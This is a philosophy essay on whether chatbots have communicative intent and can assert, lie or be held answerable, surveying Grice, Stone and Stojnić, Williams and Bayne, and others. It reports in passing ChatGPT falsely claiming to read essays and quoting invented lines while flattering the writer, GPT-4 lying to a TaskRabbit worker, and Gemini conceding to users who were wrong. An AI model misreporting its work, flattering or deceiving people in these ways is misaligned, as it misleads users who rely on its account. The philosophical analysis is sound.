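Stone and Stojnić think meaning requires much less than any of this. They begin with a conversation that the writer Amanda Guinzburg published in 2025. She asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent, and it praised them extravagantly. When she asked whether it was actually reading them, it replied that it was reading "every word" and quoted lines that weren't in them. We can call this reply false only if it meant something. Someone who thinks it meant nothing could still complain that the program produced text likely to mislead people who interpret it. Stone and Stojnić find such descriptions cumbersome and worry that the same reasoning would make human speech meaningless too.

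People often say things they don't mean. Suppose a quiz contestant wants to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but says "rats". Her answer is wrong because "rats" still meant rats, even though she intended to say "cats". Stone and Stojnić argue that the meaning depends on which word the speaker's language system selected. In most psychological models of speech, a concept automatically activates several related words, and the system selects the most active one, even if it isn't the one the speaker wanted.

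This offers another explanation of Sita's mistake. She selected the word for the animal, so what she said was false. Her intention matched her selection, so we can't tell from her case which one determines the meaning. In the quiz the two differ, and the selected word determines the meaning. If a network's activations distinguish the two senses of "bat", the network may select one of two words in much the same way.

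Stone and Stojnić use rules of language to explain what a pronoun refers to, where Hattiangadi and Schoubye use the speaker's intentions. In "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him," "him" refers to Phil if the sentence describes a result of the tickling, and to Stanley if it compares what Phil and Liz did to him. Stone and Stojnić argue that such rules can override common sense. People find "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her" odd because the comparison leads them to connect "her" with Reagan, even though the speaker obviously means Thatcher.

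But the rule about "him" applies only once something determines whether the speaker is describing a result or making a comparison, and the natural candidate is her intention. "Malik is quite tall" raises the same difficulty, since no rule of grammar determines that he is being compared with five-year-olds.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye could also point out that the quiz contestant was speaking English on purpose. Her slip shows that a word can have a meaning she didn't intend, but not that it would have had one if she had intended nothing at all. Stone and Stojnić reply with a comparison to chess, where we count a computer's output as moves because its programmers designed it to act in accordance with the rules, even though it isn't following them on purpose.

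This is a good answer to the argument about "boot". If a user in Leeds asks where her car's spare tyre is and the chatbot answers "in the boot", the conversation and the history of the word are enough to make the reply British English, without the chatbot needing to decide which kind of English to speak.

Green accepts that if the training text contains a lot about both Aristotle the philosopher and Aristotle Onassis, the shipping magnate, a model's "Aristotle" will be ambiguous unless the context shows which one it refers to. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude from such cases that the output is meaningless, but an ambiguous sentence still has meaning, unlike a random string of letters. For example, "A bat is stuck in the window" is false if the window is empty, whether "bat" means the animal or the sports equipment.

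### False statements and lies

If it takes little for a sentence to have meaning, then a chatbot's true, relevant and even completely new sentences don't show that it has communicative intent. One could still argue that chatbots have intent because their sentences have meaning and only communicative intent can give sentences meaning. Stone and Stojnić place Cappelen and Dever's forthcoming book on this side of the debate, since it treats ChatGPT as a full linguistic agent with beliefs and desires. Hattiangadi and Schoubye instead argue that chatbots' sentences lack meaning because chatbots lack intent. Both arguments assume that meaning requires intent. Slips of the tongue and messages sent to the wrong person give good reason to doubt this, at least for words in an existing language.

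Someone who agrees with Shanahan about BOT has a good reason not to call its answers meaningless, because a meaningless answer can't be false. ChatGPT's statement that it was reading every word of Guinzburg's essays was false. We can establish that just by knowing what the words mean in English and what the program had done, but to establish that ChatGPT lied, we would also need to know whether it was trying to make Guinzburg believe the statement.

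## Whether communicative intent comes in degrees

Whether ChatGPT was trying to make Guinzburg believe something, as lying would require, seems to be a yes-or-no question. With small children, the answer is often less clear. A two-year-old who says "want" and points at a cookie gets her message across, but she probably doesn't intend her father to recognise her intention, let alone to hand over the cookie partly because he recognises it. If Grice's clauses exclude her, they may be too strict, and a chatbot that doesn't satisfy them might still have a simpler kind of communicative intent, or have it to some degree.

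### Whether Grice asks too much

Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, uses the two-year-old as part of a longer objection to Grice. Adults also say much without trying to change anyone's beliefs. "How's it going?" is mostly just friendly, and an official's "I now pronounce you" works because of the official's position, whatever the official is thinking. Many animals signal to one another and coordinate their behaviour with no sign of nested intentions. Leighton concludes that Grice described one important kind of talk, but that we shouldn't require every user of language to meet his conditions.

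Leighton's examples could show that people often use language without communicative intent. Leighton reads them this way, granting that models lack such intent but holding that they still take part in language. The examples could instead show that the two-year-old does have communicative intent and that the usual account of it is too demanding. Only the second reading would help someone argue that a chatbot has communicative intent.

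The philosopher Richard Moore argued in a 2016 paper that Gricean communication is less demanding than it looks (abstract reprinted in the blog post *too sophisticated*, 2017). On the usual reading of Grice, a communicator must have a concept of belief, make complex inferences about other people's goals, and keep track of four nested states of mind, because she *intends* her audience to *believe* that she *intends* them to *believe* something. Moore holds that some "minimally Gricean" acts have the structure Grice described but need none of these abilities. For example, a child might show her father that her pointing is meant for him by catching his eye first, without thinking about his beliefs. On Moore's view, communicating this way could help children learn language and so develop the more sophisticated abilities later.

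Researchers who study other primates disagree along similar lines. Battich contrasts a strong view, that non-human primates can't have communicative intentions, with a minimal view that allows them a weaker form of Gricean communication.

Grice didn't require speakers to spell out their intentions to themselves, which makes habitual speech less of a problem for his account. A host who has said "mind the step" a thousand times can still intend his guest to be careful. Adults may not do much reasoning about other minds when they talk. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, cite evidence that they often rely on cruder shortcuts.

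The philosopher Nuhu Osman Attah draws a bolder conclusion in *Do language models lack communicative intentions?* (2025), which Leighton cites on children's speech. Attah argues that people who deny models communicative intentions rely on strong Gricean assumptions about what competence in a language requires, and that evidence about humans counts against those assumptions. Attah drops them, compares how people and models work by the same standard, and finds no good reason to suppose that models lack communicative intentions. If so, communicative intent can't distinguish human minds from language models.

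It's fair to ask for the same standard. Mandelkern and Linzen make a similar point about reference when they warn against expecting more of models than of children, who can refer to things even if they have no clear idea of their language community. But Attah's argument doesn't apply to everyone who doubts that models have communicative intent. Shanahan required only that a speaker know somebody is asking and have some idea of how the answer will affect the person asking. One can drop Grice's requirement of nested intentions and still doubt that BOT meets this weaker one.

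Removing a reason to deny that models have intentions also doesn't give us a reason to think they do. We have other evidence that the two-year-old has them. If her father hands her a banana, she pushes it away and points again, and she stops when she gets the cookie. This shows that she wanted him to do something and wasn't just practising a word. We would need similar evidence to conclude that a model has intentions.

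### Bonard's tests and a "limited sense" of intent

In *Can AI and humans genuinely communicate?*, Bonard proposes a way to collect such evidence. Any chatbot that answers a question correctly has communicated in the broad sense that biologists use, but Bonard asks about *ostensive* communication, which depends on the hearer recognising an open intention of the kind Grice described. Bonard illustrates this with a version of Grice's handkerchief example in which nothing is hidden. A detective asks Ludo who the murderer might be, and Ludo looks the detective in the eye and theatrically throws down what they both know is Merel's handkerchief. Unlike the man in Grice's version, Ludo has told the detective something.

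For a simple program, we can look for this kind of intention by reading the code. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that imitated a psychiatrist, had about 200 lines of code. When it found the word "mother", it produced a stock reply such as "Tell me more about your family". Nothing in the code could count as an intention to communicate. Bonard thinks this method fails for today's networks because we can't tell from their design what they have learned. Chalmers remarked in 2020 that GPT-3 didn't seem to have goals beyond completing text. Bonard replies that a network might acquire other goals in training because they help it complete text, such as working out what a writer intends.

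That particular goal would make the network a good reader, not a speaker. Bonard's broader point stands, though, and leads to a method with three steps:

1. List the mental capacities that the best theory of human communication requires.
2. Find or design experiments that detect those capacities through behaviour.
3. Run them on an AI system.

If the system does as well as people on a list of capacities, Bonard counts this as evidence that it can genuinely communicate with them. The list would cover meaning something by a sign, following principles like Grice's maxims, sharing common ground, knowing what words encode, inferring what they leave unsaid, and mastering the concepts involved. We don't need to agree on exact definitions first. Top marks in several English exams are good evidence of proficiency, even though there is no definition of proficiency that everyone accepts.

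The method assumes *functionalism*, the theory that a state is a belief or an intention because of what causes it and what it causes. It also requires tests of the right capacities, and most existing tests measure only whether a model can identify what another speaker meant or believed.

Despite their doubts about models' intentions, Millière and Buckner allowed in 2024 that models might have something analogous in "a limited sense". A person may set the goal, but the model can form intermediate goals to reach it, as GPT-4 did when it lied to the TaskRabbit worker.

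Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe two ways in which agency might be limited. The philosopher Patrick Butlin holds that a system is an agent if it can learn to choose outputs that help it reach a goal over several steps. Many systems built on language models arguably meet this condition. But Butlin thinks having desires requires more, including a coherent set of goals acquired through learning. Designers specify the goals of most such systems. Another philosopher, Dung, divides agency into several dimensions. Language models pursue goals to some extent, but they score low on autonomy, because they need someone to prompt them, and on efficacy, because they can't physically act on the world.

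### What a degree of intent could be

"Limited" intent might mean that a system has some parts of communicative intent but not others. Grice's examples show that this is possible. The man who plants B's handkerchief at a murder scene satisfies one of Grice's clauses, Herod presenting John's head satisfies two, and Bob satisfies all three. In Grice's view, Herod told Salome nothing, even though he satisfied two of the clauses. Counting the clauses a system satisfies shows how closely it resembles Bob, but we would need a further argument that satisfying only some of them counts as partial communicative intent.

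Each component can also be weaker or stronger. An aim may last for one word or for a week, and a speaker may know a lot about her hearer or only that someone is there. Williams and Bayne give the example of a toddler who reliably says "dino!" when she sees a picture of a dinosaur, though she has only a hazy idea of what dinosaurs are.

Finally, the concept of communicative intent may have no sharp boundary. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs wouldn't settle the matter. In a similar example from Williams and Bayne, it's debatable whether a child who can take a few hesitant steps can walk. If communicative intent is like this, we could know everything relevant about some systems and still have no definite answer as to whether they have it.

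In slides for a talk, Bender (2024) arranges machines in a series by how closely their output matches what people intended by it, rather than by any intent of the machines' own. The series goes from a metal sign to a calculator, then to a program that asks for travel details and finds flights, and then to ELIZA. She treats the sign and the calculator as representing the intent of the people behind them. For ELIZA, the only intent she can suggest is to produce text that is engaging and on topic, which she calls "tenuous" and too far removed from what the sentences mean.

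Having communicative intent to some degree is different from being unsure whether it is present. Suppose Alice sees Bob through a window with his lips moving. She may think there is a 50% chance that he's talking to her and a 50% chance that he's singing, but that doesn't mean he is half talking to her. If she opened the window, she would find out. Similarly, someone who thinks it 50% likely that a chatbot fully intends to inform her, and 50% likely that it intends nothing, should expect better experiments to settle the question. Someone else might already be certain that the chatbot has exactly half the components of communicative intent. Bonard's tests mainly address uncertainty, since each test a system passes makes it more likely that the system can communicate.

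Green and Michel doubt that speech acts come in degrees. In a passage that Williams and Bayne quote, they call promising, asserting, appointing and betting "qualitative rather than quantitative notions". It does seem odd to say that somebody partly promised to return a book. But an ability can develop gradually even if each use of it either succeeds or fails. A high jumper, for example, improves over years of practice, though each jump either clears the bar or doesn't. So even if Green and Michel are right about promises, it doesn't follow that the abilities behind them arrive all at once.

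### One fact and three systems

Suppose Alice's friend Carol plans to drive south from Kigali and thinks she'll be entering Uganda. Alice isn't sure, so she asks both BOT and a 2026 chat assistant which country is south of Rwanda. Then she tells an agent that writes her emails to make sure Carol knows it's Burundi, so that Carol can check what visa she needs.

In the table, "supported" means there is good evidence for at least a weak form of a component. "Disputed" means there is some evidence, but also a serious alternative explanation. "Unsupported" means there is no good evidence, not that anyone has shown the component to be absent.

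| Component | BOT answers Alice | Chat assistant answers Alice | Agent emails Carol |
|---|---|---|---|
| A prior aim | Unsupported: it could retrieve the name only when it has to write it | Disputed: some models settle words or topics early, but nobody has traced an aim to inform | Supported: it can keep trying until Carol has the message |
| A hearer in view | Unsupported: nothing about Alice seems to shape the answer | Supported: models pick up what users want and can adapt to it | Supported: it can work from Carol's mistake about Uganda |
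| An effect sought through recognition | Unsupported: Alice can use the answer as she would use an atlas | Unsupported: the same is true here | Disputed: the email relies on recognition, but perhaps only Alice intends this |
| Repair when misunderstood | Unsupported: it does nothing after replying | Supported: it will usually clear up a confusion that Alice mentions | Supported: it can read Carol's reply and write again |
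| Answerability for what was said | Unsupported: it can't defend or withdraw its answer | Disputed: it can do both, but may have nothing at stake | Unsupported: Alice answers for emails sent in her name |

The marks for aims and hearers are based on the experiments on planning and audience, and on what agents do when a step fails. These marks describe what such systems can do, and a particular system may do worse.

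Grice cared most about the speaker's intention that the hearer recognise the speaker's aim, and this is the intention we have the least evidence for in an agent. The email contains no map, so Carol will change her plans only if she thinks somebody is telling her something. The email therefore works in the way Grice described. Alice intends it to work that way, but the agent may only be trying to get the right sentence to Carol. To distinguish these aims, researchers could let an agent choose between telling Carol openly and secretly changing the route on her satnav. If the agent preferred to tell her even when both would get her to the right border crossing, that would be some evidence that it wanted her to recognise its aim, though it might just have learned that people dislike interference.

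Repair can be misleading too. In *Are conversational large language models speakers?*, Piwek (2024) asked two chatbots to multiply large numbers and then challenged their answers. Gemini always conceded that the user was right, even when the user clearly wasn't. ChatGPT (GPT-4o) offered to recompute after every challenge. Piwek thinks neither behaved like a speaker who cares about what it contributes to a conversation. Those models are old now, but it still matters whether an assistant repairs a misunderstanding, as when it corrects Alice for confusing Burundi with Brunei, or just agrees with whatever she says next.

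The last row shows why we can't rank the three systems on a single scale, as Shanahan's ladder ranks them for belief. The agent does better than the assistant on aims but worse on answerability, because it speaks for someone else. Williams and Bayne discuss an example by the philosopher Philip Nickel, in which a father sends his eight-year-old daughter to the shop for flour. She makes the request, but on Nickel's view her father is responsible for it. If Alice's agent only passes on her message, it is like a messenger reading from a script. But if Carol replies that she has changed her route and the agent explains, unasked, how this affects her visa, it has said something Alice never thought of. Williams and Bayne argue that a proxy with this much freedom needs the mental capacities of an ordinary speaker. So calling the agent a proxy doesn't tell us whether it has intent of its own.

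### The edge of assertion

Williams and Bayne defend an intermediate position on whether chatbots can assert things. They see three reasons to think so:

- Post-training can give a chatbot's sentences the function of being informative.
- Chatbots also ask questions, give warnings and tell stories, and we treat a false sentence in a story differently from a false answer.
- Chatbots can often defend, explain and withdraw what they have said.

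They also take seriously the objections that chatbots don't understand their words, lack beliefs and intentions, can't represent a hearer's mind, and aren't subject to the norms of assertion.

One way to accommodate both sides is fictionalism, the view that we play make-believe when we talk to a chatbot. The philosopher Fintan Mallory, who defends this view, holds that the only difference between a chatbot and a calculator is that the chatbot is a better prop for the game. Williams and Bayne reply that a chatbot really is closer than a calculator to being a speaker.

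Williams and Bayne instead call chatbots *proto-asserters*, which have only some of the features of assertion, or have them in a limited form. They compare them to a toddler who is asked what she did today and says "zoo!" She seems to be doing something like what her older brother does when he says that he went to the zoo. But she may only partly grasp what the word means and what her listener knows. Williams and Bayne think it more plausible that she is on her way to asserting things than that she suddenly crosses a hidden threshold.

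Williams and Bayne argue that most of the objections show only that chatbots have the relevant features partially. For intentions, they cite work by Todd and colleagues on *function vectors*, patterns of activation that stand for a task, such as translating from English into Spanish or naming a country's capital. By changing these patterns, researchers can start or interrupt the task across a wide range of texts. Williams and Bayne suggest that the patterns may guide what a model does in something like the way intentions do. Williams has since returned to the subject in a paper discussed in *Do Language Models Have Intentions?*, an AITEC Philosophy Podcast episode about whether models have internal representations that resemble intentions rather than beliefs.

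Williams and Bayne illustrate a problem for this position with an example from Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn. A thermometer has a button that users press when a reading is wrong, and after enough presses, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. It responds to criticism, so it might seem to be a proto-asserter as well. Williams and Bayne answer that it can't explain or defend its readings, switch to asking questions or do most of the other things that asserters do. This is reasonable, but they don't say how many of these abilities a proto-asserter needs, or which ones matter most.

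Williams and Bayne suggest that proto-assertion may require only some sensitivity to what the audience knows and needs. A system could therefore be a proto-asserter without wanting anyone to recognise its intentions, which is what Grice thought distinctive of telling. The comparison with toddlers doesn't show that chatbots want this, and Williams and Bayne acknowledge that chatbots and toddlers have different profiles. A chatbot can defend a claim about Burundi at length, which no toddler can, but a toddler telling her father about the zoo wants him to know about it and may tug at his sleeve until he listens.

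### Whether models miss a threshold altogether

Other philosophers think that chatbots lack something essential to speech, without which the other components aren't enough. Reto Gubelmann argued in 2024 that language models can't perform speech acts because speaking is a kind of acting and models aren't agents, though his paper's title adds the qualification "(For Now)". According to Williams and Bayne, Gubelmann denies that models can form intentions and also stresses that they have no intrinsic interests, so nothing matters to them for its own sake. On this view, a better plan or a more detailed picture of the hearer wouldn't bring a model any closer to telling someone something.

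In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn reach a similar conclusion about assertion. They require that an asserter's output have the function of describing things, and that others be able to sanction the asserter. As Williams and Bayne explain it, someone can be sanctioned only if losing credibility would be bad for them. The thermometer can't be sanctioned in this way, and Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that current chatbots can be. Leighton adds that a responsible speaker treats earlier statements as commitments. A model may conclude that "action A is correct" in one conversation and the opposite in another, without any pressure to reconcile them.

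Williams and Bayne complain that Gubelmann, like others who reject chatbot assertion outright, doesn't explain why chatbots seem to assert things. A more direct reply is that someone can intend to tell another person something without having anything at stake. A dying woman who tells a stranger where she has buried her money has no more use for her reputation, but she certainly means to tell him. Gubelmann could answer that she still cares about something, such as who gets the money, and that a being that cared about nothing would have no reason to speak. This is a serious point about where intentions come from, but it assumes that an aim isn't really a system's own if someone else gave it that aim. A receptionist passing on a message is a counterexample, because her aim is her own even though someone else gave it to her.

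The point about commitment is more convincing as a claim about responsibility than about communicative intent. We don't hold a three-year-old to what she said last week, and she may contradict it, but she can still mean to tell us that there's a spider in the bath. An assistant without lasting commitments would be a poor partner for promises and contracts, but that wouldn't show that it has no intention to inform Alice within a single conversation.

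In *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, Almotahari (2025) gives a different argument for a threshold, starting from what we owe the people we talk to. Almotahari says that cooperative speakers have *discursive respect* for each other, a disposition to give the other person's conversational goal its proper weight in deciding what to say, and to act accordingly. Suppose you ask a lost-looking stranger whether he needs help. He says yes and starts to explain, and you reply that you were only curious and wish him luck. You have let him down, because your question started a joint activity in which each of you owed the other some consideration.

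The argument then runs as follows:

1. If someone shows us discursive respect in a joint conversation, we owe them the same in return. Otherwise, we are taking advantage of their effort.
2. We don't owe it to language models. Someone who closes the tab while a chatbot is still replying doesn't owe it an apology, whereas someone who walks away from a person in mid-sentence does.
3. So language models don't have discursive respect for us.
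4. Cooperative speech requires discursive respect, and assertion requires the ability to speak cooperatively.
5. So language models can't assert anything.

Almotahari also considers the suggestion that models have a machine equivalent of respect, "quasi-respect", which plays the same role. Almotahari replies that if it did, we would owe models something in return for that too. Some users feel that they should be polite to chatbots. Almotahari compares them to players who dislike hurting a virtual dog, though they know it isn't real.

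The weakest step in Almotahari's argument is the inference from what we owe models to what they are like. Almotahari suggests that we owe them no respect because they can't suffer the kind of harm that disrespect causes, such as being made to feel small. But that reason would apply equally to a system that always gave our goals their proper weight but couldn't be hurt. If we owe models no respect for that reason, this is evidence that they aren't vulnerable, not that they take no account of us. Almotahari could define discursive respect to include vulnerability, but would then have to show that nobody can cooperate in a conversation without being vulnerable.

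Almotahari says very young children don't owe us discursive respect, because we manage the conversation for them. They can make assertions in the everyday sense and pass on knowledge, but not in the way adults do when they cooperate. By the same reasoning, a chatbot might tell us things in the everyday sense without asserting them in Almotahari's stricter one. Almotahari also allows that models may have beliefs and other attitudes. So the argument, if it works, excludes models from a demanding form of cooperation between equals. Grice's clauses don't require that much, since even a liar with no respect for his victim can satisfy them.
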